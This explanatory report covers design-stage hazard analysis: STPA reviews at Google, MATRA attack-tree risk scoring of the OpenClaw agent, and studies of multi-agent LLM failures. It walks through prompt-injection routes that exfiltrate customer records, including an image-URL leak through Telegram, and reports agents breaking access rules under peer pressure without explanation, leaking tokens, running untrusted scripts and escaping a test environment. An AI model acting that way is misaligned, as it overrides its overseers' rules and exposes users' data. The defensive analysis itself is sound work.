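A typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, far fewer than a data flow diagram of 100 nodes, but engineers can draw simplified data flow diagrams too. The more important difference is that STPA reviewers have to write down what each controller is supposed to achieve and what information it needs.

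### A road-closure system that nobody had built yet

Google's clearest example of a design-stage review comes from Google Maps. Theo Klein, a Maps engineer, describes it in the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The planned system would receive files of road closures from an outside provider, compare each new file with the previous one, and add or delete closures on the map to match the differences. Everyone who looked at the design approved it.

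Klein asked how the system could fail to add a closure that should be on the map. Suppose a parade closes 25th Street. The closure appears in the second file but not in the first, so the program sends a request to add it, and the request fails. The third file also lists the closure, so the program finds no difference from the second file and never retries the request. Google Maps then routes drivers down 25th Street during the parade.

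The mistake was to assume that the previous file always matched the map. Klein and colleagues show a revised control structure in which the program also gets feedback about which closures are actually on Google Maps. They stress that no component failed. That is a slight exaggeration, since the trouble starts with a failed request, but one failed request shouldn't cause the system to lose a closure permanently.

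The reviewers found three problems in the first hour and a half, and the developers asked for another session. Five engineers spent a combined total of about 27 hours finding and fixing seven design flaws. The fixes took little work because the engineers only had to rewrite the design document.

### What Google gained and what it found hard to teach

Google first used STPA in 2020 and has since analysed some of its most complex systems with it. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, an analysis takes engineer-weeks of work, and the analyses together have found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. Google dealt with them using a mix of quick fixes and planned engineering. That is an impressive result for a company that already had experienced reliability engineers. But Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't report how many of the scenarios were likely to happen, or how many an ordinary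 design review would have caught. It would take an experiment to find out the second number.

Some of the most useful findings came from simple questions. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer who appears on the podcast with Klein, says the reviewers often find broken feedback. The next most common problem is that when Snover asks a team what its system is for, nobody can answer.

Teaching other people to do this has been harder. Google began in 2021 with a class of 40. The early lessons used accidents such as the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, and the students couldn't see how these applied to software. The instructors then tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Each of the seven participants brought a completely different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

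The hardest thing to teach was how much detail to include. A diagram with too little would not show the data collectors that supply the usage figure, and too much would produce another 100-node diagram. Holthaus says people need time, practice and help from an expert to get this right.

Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, built around a real example from the company. Registration filled within days, but only about half the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. By the time Holthaus wrote, Google was preparing short recordings with homework and templates so engineers could start an analysis before an expert joined them.

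Klein says on the podcast that Google usually does about 20% of an STPA analysis, although he and his colleagues describe the method's product as a comprehensive list of the ways a system can have a loss. By the 20% mark, the reviewers have generally found so much that they run out of time. Those reviewing the road-closure system had examined roughly a fifth of its control structure when they found the seven flaws. Snover explains that the full method suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem, and that commercial software needs a version that takes less effort.

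Google's engineers also avoid ranking scenarios by probability, because they seldom have enough data to estimate it. Instead, they consider how many ways a scenario can occur and how much it would cost to prevent. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a dangerous flaw could remain in the other four-fifths of the diagram, and the reviewers have no particular reason to expect the worst flaw to be in the part they choose first.

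### Would the review have prevented the outage?

The boldest claim for STPA at Google comes from a pilot study that Falzone and Thomas published in 2021 as *STPA at Google*. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), two engineers worked on the study part-time for five months, identified defects, and judged that an analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

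For this to be true, the reviewers would have had to find the flaw each time, the owners would have had to prioritize it over other work, and the fix would have had to be good enough. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of success, the review would have prevented an incident only about one time in three. After an incident, it is easy to assume that the flaw would certainly have been found and fixed, because everyone now knows which flaw mattered.

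The account of the quota incident has the same problem. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the scenario with the wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the adjuster, but they don't say whether they did the analysis before or after the outage. If they did it after, they may have noticed the scenario because they already knew what had caused the outage.

Before an accident, a reviewer has a long list of possible design flaws and doesn't know which of them will cause an outage. Leveson's view of accidents makes this especially easy to forget in hindsight. The blog post *Safe by design?* (2020) explains her view that a design should contain controls that eliminate or reduce the hazards, so an accident points to a fault in the design. Anyone who investigates an accident on this basis will find a design flaw, and may well conclude that a design review would have found it too.

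The people who made the estimate also had an interest in the method. Thomas is a co-author of its standard handbook, and Falzone leads STPA analyses at Google. They were well qualified to judge what STPA can find, but their estimate would be more convincing if engineers with no stake in the method had reached the same conclusion.

Thomas and colleagues offer evidence less vulnerable to hindsight. They report that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws led to a major outage, when reviewers could not have known about the outage. The outages still happened, so finding the flaws was not enough to prevent them. Thomas and colleagues don't explain why, and they don't say how many other critical flaws the reviewers reported that never caused trouble.

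The road-closure review also came first, and Klein and colleagues describe the result as an incident that never happened. They may be right, but nobody can confirm that the review prevented an incident, because ordinary testing might have revealed the missing closures before the launch, or a developer might have noticed the problem while writing the code.

A fairer test would use design documents from before several known outages. Reviewers who had never heard of the outages would list and rank the flaws they found, and other engineers would compare the lists with what happened. A second group could do an ordinary design review of the same documents. Google presumably has the documents and the outage records. Without such a test, the pilot is good evidence that STPA can describe the causes of real outages, but much weaker evidence about how many it would have prevented.

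### When the controller is a learned model

The quota adjuster followed a formula that engineers could read. If Google replaced the formula with a neural network that predicts how much capacity each service will need, reviewers could still draw the control structure and find the missing notice to the engineers. But they would struggle to work out when the network might turn a correct usage figure into a bad quota, because the design document wouldn't contain the network's rules. This difficulty motivates *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA for controllers that learn by trial and error. The steps of STPA correspond clearly to the parts of a conventional system, but engineers have to reinterpret them when a trained network makes the decisions.

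In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined the whole process in more detail by applying STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. From this work they developed a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

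Rismani and colleagues widen the analysis beyond the model itself to how people collect the data, build the model and use it, because developers control a model's training data and design but not exactly what it learns. For the imaginary capacity predictor, the reviewers would include the team that chooses the training data and might ask whether the data covers the busiest weeks of the year. The list of losses also grows. For the image generators, it includes loss of creativity and diversity, which would not normally appear in the analysis of a nuclear plant.

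The control structure also becomes less stable, because a component's role can depend on how people use it. The sepsis model is supposed to advise doctors, who make the final decision. But if the hospital requires doctors to follow the model's alerts, the model is effectively in control. A reviewer can't see this from the software, so they have to ask about the hospital's rules.

Rismani and colleagues could list unsafe control actions without changing the method much. But they needed an extra category when searching for causes, because an AI system's capabilities can change after the review. Developers retrain or update a model, or people start using it for new tasks, and the old safeguards may no longer fit. If Google retrained the capacity predictor every month, the control structure would look the same, but the predictor's decisions would change. The engineers would need to repeat at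 least part of the review each time.

PHASE makes sense as a list of things to think about, but the evidence for it is thin. The lead author did all three analyses and then wrote the guideline from that experience. Experts and published research provided a check on the hazards, but the check couldn't show how many another analyst would have found or missed. The work also took far longer than Klein's hour and a half. For the insulin system alone, the lead author met researchers monthly for eight months.

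Engineers have since started using language models to do the hazard analysis itself, which creates another system to review. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers built such a tool and applied STPA to it. They treated the language model as one of several controllers, along with the software that validates its answers, the gate that controls what leaves the tool, and the engineer on call. The hazards they found included an unlogged call to the model, a report e-mailed with unresolved validation errors, and a system description that someone had tampered with to steer the analysis.

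## Estimating the risk of the OpenClaw personal agent from its architecture

Google's reviewers avoid ranking scenarios by probability, but someone with a small budget still has to decide which safeguard to add first. They can do this by estimating the risk of a design with and without each safeguard. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw had already been built, but the method needs only documents and settings.

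### What OpenClaw can read, do and remember

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects a language model to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The agent reads messages, web pages, e-mails and documents. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, the agent can run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), change files, use network services and send messages to anyone. Users can also add extensions, called "skills", from a public marketplace.

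OpenClaw keeps transcripts, long-term memories and the credentials for its outside services on disk. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found that the agent stores text from web pages, user commands and output from skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. Text from a stranger's web page can therefore influence the agent long after it read the page.

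By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. Its developers regard this as a convenience for a trusted user. They also say that prompt injection is unsolved and, like Microsoft's red team, advise limiting what a manipulated model could do.

One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes sandboxing as off by default, but a diagram in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* labels the sandbox as the default. A reviewer who relied on the diagram would assess a safer system than most users have.

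### Seven assets and nine harms

The risk also depends on how someone sets up the agent. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer who runs an online booking platform alone. The developer gives the agent instructions through Telegram and lets it answer customers' support e-mails. The agent can query the live customer database, which the website, the payment program and the reporting dashboard also use. A file in the agent's workspace contains the database password.

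The reviewer draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets. For each one, the reviewer asks how much harm would follow if someone saw it, changed it or made it unavailable. Harm is low if recovery is quick, moderate if it takes noticeable effort, and high if the disruption is major and perhaps permanent. This produced seven assets and nine harms:

| Asset | Harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Someone steals the keys to outside services | High |
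| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or passwords leak | High |
| Long-term memory | Someone plants false memories | Moderate |
| The agent | Someone weakens its security settings | High |
| Database | Someone steals customer records | High |
| Database | Heavy queries stop bookings and payments | High |
| Database | Booking or invoice records become wrong | High |
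| Customers | The agent sends them messages that trick them out of their passwords | High |

Since eight of the nine ratings are the same, they hardly help the developer choose. The exception, a moderate rating for planted instructions, seems too low because such instructions could lead to any of the other eight harms. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a malicious web page planted lasting instructions in OpenClaw, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands.

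The reviewer then chooses who or what might cause the harm. Van hamme and colleagues chose a malicious customer with little technical ability, a more capable competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents.

### From a support e-mail to stolen records

The next step is to draw an attack tree for each harm, using a type of diagram that the security specialist Bruce Schneier described in 1999. Each tree starts with the harm at the top, then lists the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for achieving them, and the specific routes through this system.

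To steal customer records, a malicious customer has to manipulate the model and get the data out. The attacker could manipulate the model by hiding instructions in an e-mail attachment. The agent would then look up other customers' records and could send them out with a shell command or by e-mail. It could also reply to the developer on Telegram with an image whose web address contains the records. Telegram automatically requests the image from the attacker's server, which sends the records there.

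The reviewer rates each route in two steps. Comparing the attacker's ability with the skill the route requires gives a "capability fit". The reviewer then judges how likely the route is to succeed against the existing defences, and combines the two ratings using a fixed table:

| Capability fit | Low chance against defences | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
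| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

When an attacker could take any of several routes, the reviewer uses the likelihood of the most likely one, because the attacker will choose the easiest route. If an attack requires several objectives to succeed, the reviewer uses the lowest likelihood among them. The reviewer scores likelihood and harm as 1, 2 or 3 each, then multiplies the two scores to get a risk from 1 (very low) to 9 (very high). For accidents, the reviewer replaces capability fit with an estimate of how often the model makes the mistake by itself.

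### Before and after the safeguards

Van hamme and colleagues recalculated three of the nine risks with safeguards in place:

| Harm and cause | Safeguard | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer steals records | Sandbox without network access | 9 | 9 |
| Malicious customer steals records | List of permitted e-mail recipients, and removal of suspicious web addresses from replies | 9 | 3 |
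| Competitor stops bookings with heavy queries | Limits on the time, cost and number of queries | 9 | 3 |
| Agent corrupts records by accident | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

The sandbox blocks the shell command, but it doesn't block e-mails or Telegram messages, because the gateway sends those from outside the sandbox. The sandbox also doesn't reduce the risk of the other two harms, because the agent needs access to the database to do its job.

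The fall from 9 to 3 for stolen records looks too optimistic. The agent answers support e-mails, so the list of permitted recipients would have to include customers, and the thief is a customer. The agent could put the stolen records in its reply. To prevent that, the developer would need a stricter control, such as letting the agent look up only the records of the customer it is answering.

The result also depends on how much skill the assessor judges an attacker would need to get the data out. Under MATRA's tables, the risk falls to 3 only if this takes at least moderate skill. If it takes little skill, the capability fit is high, the blocked routes still count as moderately likely, and the risk is 6.

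In the accident, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". The command cancels paid bookings too, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment program attempts refunds.

Read-only access, an example of least privilege, would prevent this mistake, but it would also prevent the agent from carrying out the request correctly. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent. If the developer prefers read-only access, they also have to remove the password file from the workspace, or the agent could log in with the old account.

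The starting score of 6 for this accident is debatable. The researchers rate accidental database corruption as moderate harm, but MATRA uses the highest rating for any cause, which here is the rating for deliberate attacks. With the accidental rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2. The safeguard would still help, but the problem would look less urgent.

### The same tree with percentages

When likelihood has only three levels, a safeguard can make a real difference without changing the score, but percentages can show that difference. Suppose a malicious e-mail has a 20% chance of taking control of the agent. If it does, the shell command, the outgoing e-mail and the image address each have a 50% chance of getting the records out.

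For steps that must all succeed, the reviewer multiplies the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. For alternatives, the reviewer can more easily calculate the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from 100%. If the three ways out are independent, they all fail 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so at least one works 87.5% of the time. The chance of theft is then 0.2 × 0.875 = 17.5% per e-mail.

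| Design | Calculation | Chance of theft per e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) | 17.5% |
| A sandbox blocks the shell command | 0.2 × (1 − 0.5²) | 15% |
| A filter stops half of the injections | 0.1 × (1 − 0.5³) | 8.75% |
| Each way out works only 5% of the time | 0.2 × (1 − 0.95³) | 2.9% |

A reviewer can easily overestimate the risk by assuming too much independence. They might draw three branches, each starting with an injection, ending with one way out, and having a 10% chance of success. Treating the branches as independent gives 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is impossible because the injection itself works only 20% of the time. All three branches start with the same injected instruction, so the reviewer should count it once.

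When an attack requires several steps to succeed, assuming they are independent can make a design look safer than it is. Suppose the developer adds a second model to approve outgoing messages, and malicious e-mails fool it 20% of the time, as they do the first. If the two models fail independently, an e-mail fools both only 4% of the time. But if both read the same e-mail and the same wording works on both, the figure could be close to 20%. MITRE describes a similar problem with OpenClaw's safeguards. An attacker who got in through a single malicious link could turn off requests for the user's confirmation and break out of the sandbox.

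MATRA's rule doesn't assume independence. The chance that at least one alternative works can't be lower than the chance of the best one, and the chance that all the necessary steps succeed can't be higher than the chance of the hardest one. In the small tree, the rule gives 20% both with and without the sandbox, since the injection remains the hardest step. In MATRA's own assessment, the open e-mail and Telegram routes likewise kept the score at 9.

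Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can underestimate the risk when several moderate routes exist. They recommend also assessing all the feasible routes together, and by that measure the sandbox does help a little.

### Borrowing scores from known vulnerabilities

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use the same rule for combining steps but take their inputs from public records of software vulnerabilities. They studied the design of a healthcare assistant that answers patients' and clinicians' questions using health records and outside tools. Their attack–defence trees also show each safeguard next to the steps it makes harder.

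The numbers come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating the severity of software flaws. Its exploitability score multiplies 8.22 by four factors: how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. A simple attack over the internet that requires no privileges or user action scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the maximum. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the factors of a known vulnerability that resembles it. They add the harm only once, at the top of the tree, so that they don't count the same harm several times in a long attack.

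In one tree, the attacker uses prompt injection to interfere with medical treatment. The attacker first has to gain control of the channel that carries prompts to the model. There are five ways to do this, including malware on a user's computer (3.89) and a stolen access key (2.07). The attacker then has to deliver the malicious instruction.

| Safeguards | Controlling the channel | Delivering the instruction | Whole attack |
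|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Checks and filters on prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Protection against all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Both, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

(Protecting the channel also lowers the score for delivery, because Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that a difficult way in makes the next step harder.)

Human approval is the most expensive safeguard on their four-level cost scale, but it does not lower the final score. They consider this result useful because it shows where more spending achieves little, though they still see approval as a last resort for dangerous actions.

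The tree requires the attacker to control the prompt channel even for indirect injection, and this flaw affects the comparison. Someone who plants instructions in an outside medical database doesn't need a doctor's password or a stolen key. Stronger logins would therefore lower the score for this attack without making it harder. If planted instructions are the main worry, the filters and human approval should be rated higher than they are here.

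Without safeguards, many of the attacks in the study have the same overall severity score, about 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores match because most of these attacks are easy to carry out over a network and cause one serious type of harm. They recommend using the scores mainly to compare designs, and looking at the tree to see how attacks with equal scores differ.

### How much do the guesses matter?

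One could object that all these likelihoods are guesses. MATRA's are based on expert judgement, and Nagaraja and Bahsi's are based on flaws in other software. Experts also aren't always consistent. OpenClaw's developers rate both the theft of credentials and the execution of an attacker's commands as medium likelihood and critical impact, yet they call the first a critical risk and the second a high one. Outsiders' labels may be even less reliable. OpenClaw reports that its maintainers closed 95 of 109 security reports labelled "critical" as invalid, although they were judging their own software.

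Reviewers can replace some guesses with measurements, even at the design stage, because the language model usually exists before the system around it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and five related agents. Attacks succeeded less often in later stages, such as gaining extra privileges or sending data out. The agents often treated early steps, such as listing folders or probing a network, as ordinary troubleshooting. Van hamme and colleagues also want to use test results to improve their ratings. But a measured rate applies to the attacks tested, and a real attacker may find a more effective attack.

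Comparing two designs takes less accuracy than predicting how often an incident will happen. In the small tree, restricting the ways out gives a lower risk (2.9%) than filtering injections (8.75%). Both figures scale with the assumed 20% chance of a successful injection, so changing it to 2% or 80% would not change which design has the lower risk. The other guesses also have some room for error. For example, restricting the ways out remains the better choice until each one works about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

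Predicting incidents is much harder. The reviewer would need to know the injections' success rate accurately and how many malicious e-mails will arrive. At 2.9% per e-mail, 20 independent attempts have a 44% chance of at least one theft. The attempts may not be independent, since wording that fails once will probably fail again.

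## Why teams of language-model agents fail

OpenClaw is a single agent, but many systems divide a job among several. One agent might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected and read logs of such teams at work to see what went wrong. Some of the failures they found would not have appeared in separate tests of each agent.

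### 1,642 logs and 14 failure modes

The researchers gave tasks from existing tests to seven open-source agent teams. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, wrote small programs such as chess and Sudoku games. HyperAgent fixed software bugs, AG2 solved math problems, and a team that the researchers built carried out tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines.

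For the first 150 or so logs, the labellers worked without a list of failures. They described each problem in their own words, compared their descriptions, and continued until new logs stopped producing new kinds of problem. This took each labeller over 20 hours. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
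| System design | Disobeying the task | An agent ignores a requirement of the task |
| System design | Disobeying the role | An agent does another agent's job |
| System design | Step repetition | The agents redo finished work |
| System design | Loss of history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state |
| System design | Missing the end | The agents don't recognise when to stop |
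| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The agents start again for no good reason |
| Inter-agent misalignment | No request for clarification | An agent guesses when information is unclear or missing |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Derailment | The agents drift away from the task |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs |
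| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent tells it |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's reasoning leads to one action and it takes another |
| Task verification | Premature ending | The agents stop before finishing |
| Task verification | Missing or incomplete checks | Nobody checks all of the result |
| Task verification | Incorrect checks | An agent checks the result badly |

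Three labellers then marked the same five logs independently. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, kappa was 0.92 on five new logs and 0.84 on another five.

These three people had written the definitions, so they could agree more easily than outsiders. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gave other labellers four categories derived from the same list and asked them to choose the main one for each failure. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for three people, was only 0.62.

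Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label the rest of the logs. It agreed with the experts on 94% of the labels, but this overstates its accuracy because most modes are absent from most logs, so a labeller who usually answers "no" will usually be right. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance agreement by the largest possible improvement. The kappa for o1 was 0.77, which implies that chance would give about 74% agreement, since (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.77. The test used only the last five logs, or 70 yes-or-no answers.

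The published dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 logs. System design accounts for about 44% of the failures in it, inter-agent misalignment for 32% and task verification for 24%. These shares are rough. *MASIF* (2026) used a much newer model to look for hidden failures in 1,048 of these logs and several hundred others. Two people checked a sample of 45 logs and found 21 failures the model had missed, but only five of the 21 were found by both.

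The names of the groups also suggest causes, but the labels mostly describe symptoms. An agent that ignores a requirement counts as a system design failure, but Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the reason could be a badly designed team, a vague request from the user, or a model that misunderstands its instructions or fails to follow them. A mismatch between reasoning and action counts as inter-agent misalignment, even though it can happen to an agent working alone. In an earlier version of the study, with just over 200 logs, this mismatch made up 14 of the 37 percentage points for inter-agent misalignment. Withholding information and ignoring another agent, which require at least two agents, together made up less than 2 points.

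Reviewers should be careful about using the 14 modes as a checklist. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub, including some that arose while developers were building and maintaining their systems. About 63% of these failures were of types that did not match any of the 14 modes.

### A login that could never work

One AppWorld log shows how a team can fail even though its members do more or less what their roles require. A supervisor agent had the user's passwords and contact details, and each app had a specialist agent that could read the app's documentation. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an e-mail address and a password. According to the documentation, the username was a phone number, but the phone agent tried the e-mail address anyway. The login failed, and the phone agent reported that the credentials were incorrect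 and asked for the right ones.

The supervisor had not seen the documentation, so it had no indication that the username format was wrong. The phone agent had seen it but didn't have the phone number. After several more rejected logins, the task failed. Cemri and colleagues classify the failure as information withholding, and they also fault the supervisor for not asking what was wrong. In STPA's terms, the supervisor lacked the feedback it needed to choose a better command.

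A reviewer could find this weakness in the design by asking what information each agent needs and which agent has it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agent teams, describes a classification of hand-over failures that would help. Information can be missing, as it was here, or wrong. Two agents can also use the same name for different things, or an agent can receive a job it can't do.

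In another log, AG2 received a math problem about Monica, who was making gift bows. The problem didn't say how much ribbon she had or how big the bows were. One agent correctly replied that nobody could solve it without more information. Its partner, whose role was to keep the work moving, told it to continue and put the final answer in a box. The first agent explained the difficulty again and got the same reply.

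Both agents kept to their roles. The designers had given the conversation a way to end with an answer, but apparently no way to end without one. This is probably the easiest kind of failure to catch at the design stage, because a reviewer only has to ask how each conversation can end.

### Changing the team but not the model

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a better design would help. ChatDev already had agents that reviewed the code, but they approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves. They had checked superficial things, such as whether the code compiled and had comments, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

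The researchers tried two changes while keeping the same model (GPT-4o) and the same user requests. One was clearer descriptions of the agents' roles. The other was an added step in which an agent compares the program with the task's overall purpose.

| Version of ChatDev | Success rate | Tasks completed out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 8 |
| Clearer roles | 34.4% | 11 |
| Additional check against the task's purpose | 40.6% | 13 |

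Going from 8 tasks to 13 is a large improvement for one extra step, and it didn't require a better model. But the numbers are small and language models vary from run to run. If the new version gained seven tasks and lost two, for example, tossing a coin for each of those nine tasks would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

Even with the extra check, 19 of the 32 programs failed, although these were simple games with plenty of examples online. The researchers conclude that reliable teams need deeper changes to how agents communicate, remember and check one another's work. They chose their two changes after studying ChatDev's failures. A design-stage reviewer wouldn't have had those failures to study, but could still have asked which agent would notice an illegal chess move.

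Some failures are harder to blame on the design. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard daily Wordle game, it wrote one with a short fixed list of words. They then explicitly asked for a new random word each day and no fixed list, and ChatDev used a fixed list again. They see this as a fault in how the team of agents interprets requests, but it could just as well be a weak model failing to follow an instruction.

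### Small errors and missing connections

One common explanation for why long jobs fail is that small errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time and a single error ruins the result, the job succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

The other explanation is that the failure arises only from how the agents interact. Suppose that in 10% of jobs, one agent needs a fact that only another agent has, and the plan doesn't provide for sharing it. Those jobs fail no matter how well each agent performs its own steps.

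| Success at each of 20 steps | Whole job, if only errors at the steps matter | Whole job, with a missing connection in 10% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 60% |
| 98%, with three agents voting on each step | 98% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Testing every step separately would give the estimates in the middle column, which are up to 10 percentage points too optimistic. The error is largest when the agents are perfect, because every failure then comes from the plan.

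The two problems need different remedies. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus to make up for errors by individual agents. With three independent agents and a majority vote, a step succeeds 0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 = 99.9% of the time, which explains the second row of the table. But voting would not have helped with the login, because three phone agents with the same e-mail address would all have failed and agreed that the credentials were wrong. Voting also helps much less if the agents share a model and tend to make the same mistakes.

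The calculation is simplified, since real agents can notice an error and go back. Some failures also fit both explanations. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first lists the agents to recruit. If the list is in the wrong format, the run ends without an answer. With a small model from the Qwen family, such errors caused more than half the failures on two of three tests. A tester could have found this problem by examining the recruiting step alone, but only if they knew which format the next step required.

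Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models will not be enough to prevent these failures, because even organisations of capable people can fail if they are badly structured. This is reasonable, but the login case supports it less than it seems to, because a better model in the phone agent's place would probably have told the supervisor what it had read, that the username was a phone number. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, so the study's failure rates are a poor guide to how often a team built today would fail.

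### What newer studies add

Some problems continue with newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) let agents consult a stronger model and classified the remaining failures using the 14 modes. Verification failures were still common on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. The agents also often ignored the stronger model's advice there if they didn't choose when to consult it. They ignored it much less often on another test, τ²-bench. Adding an adviser to a design therefore creates a new way for it to fail, since agents can ignore the advice.

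*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) makes a similar point about roles, using a method that lists a system's specific failures from its logs. The method found 13 kinds of role failure in a team with clearly different roles and none in a simple pair of solver and checker. It requires logs, so it can't replace a design review, but a reviewer could still ask what benefit each additional role brings.

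*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to what a design-stage reviewer needs. It compares ways of organising agents that estimate a probability. When the agents worked in sequence, the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. When they criticised one another's answers, a correct minority gave in to the majority. The study concludes that predicting such failures from the specification alone "appears feasible". These are individual cases, though, and a stronger test would have reviewers write down their predictions before anyone ran the agents.

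### Teammates who change their minds

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what its teammates do. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes a 2026 experiment at the security company Check Point. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. To obey the rule, it had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers.

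Direct persuasion backfired. The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs without it, but in only 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and in 9% when they argued that breaking the rule would cost less than leaving work unfinished. The agent behaved very differently when teammates first promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder:

| Teammates who changed their minds | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
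|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 98% |

The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed its mind, and it never cited a teammate as the reason. In about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation. An investigator who had only that agent's log would therefore miss its teammates' influence.

The experiment used one model in one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, leaving plenty of room for teammates to affect the result. The agent had also seen an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. If eight colleagues first refused to open the folder and then opened it, the agent might have taken this as evidence that the message was true. Laurmaa also suggests that a change of mind may signal new information. In that case "peer pressure" is a misleading name, but the practical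 problem is the same. Testing the agent without these reversals would have shown a violation rate of 44% rather than 98%.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that one of the agents cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

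Seoul Shinmun's *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere tested six recent models in 16 simulated workplaces. They varied whether another agent advised skipping a safety procedure, whether the agent remembered earlier exceptions, and whether a boss ordered it to act first and get approval later. Without these influences, agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases. One combination of two influences raised this to 60.1%, but all three together raised it only to 50.3%. A reviewer therefore can't estimate the combined effect of such influences by adding up their separate effects.

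Better models can also prevent some failures between agents. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, the company AE Studio had coding agents repair a pricing service while keeping a token secret. On a forum, other agents offered the solution in return for the token and also required the coding agents to run an untrusted script. The coding agents gave up the token in 15% of these trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every time in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for many of the leaks.

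A design can also rely less on the model to prevent these failures. Laurmaa recommends enforcing access rules outside the model, where messages from teammates can't change them. If the finance agent's account had lacked permission to open the folder, the agent could not have opened it, whatever its teammates wrote. This is least privilege again, and a reviewer can check whether each rule in an agent's instructions is also enforced as a permission.

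### Orders from a trusted colleague

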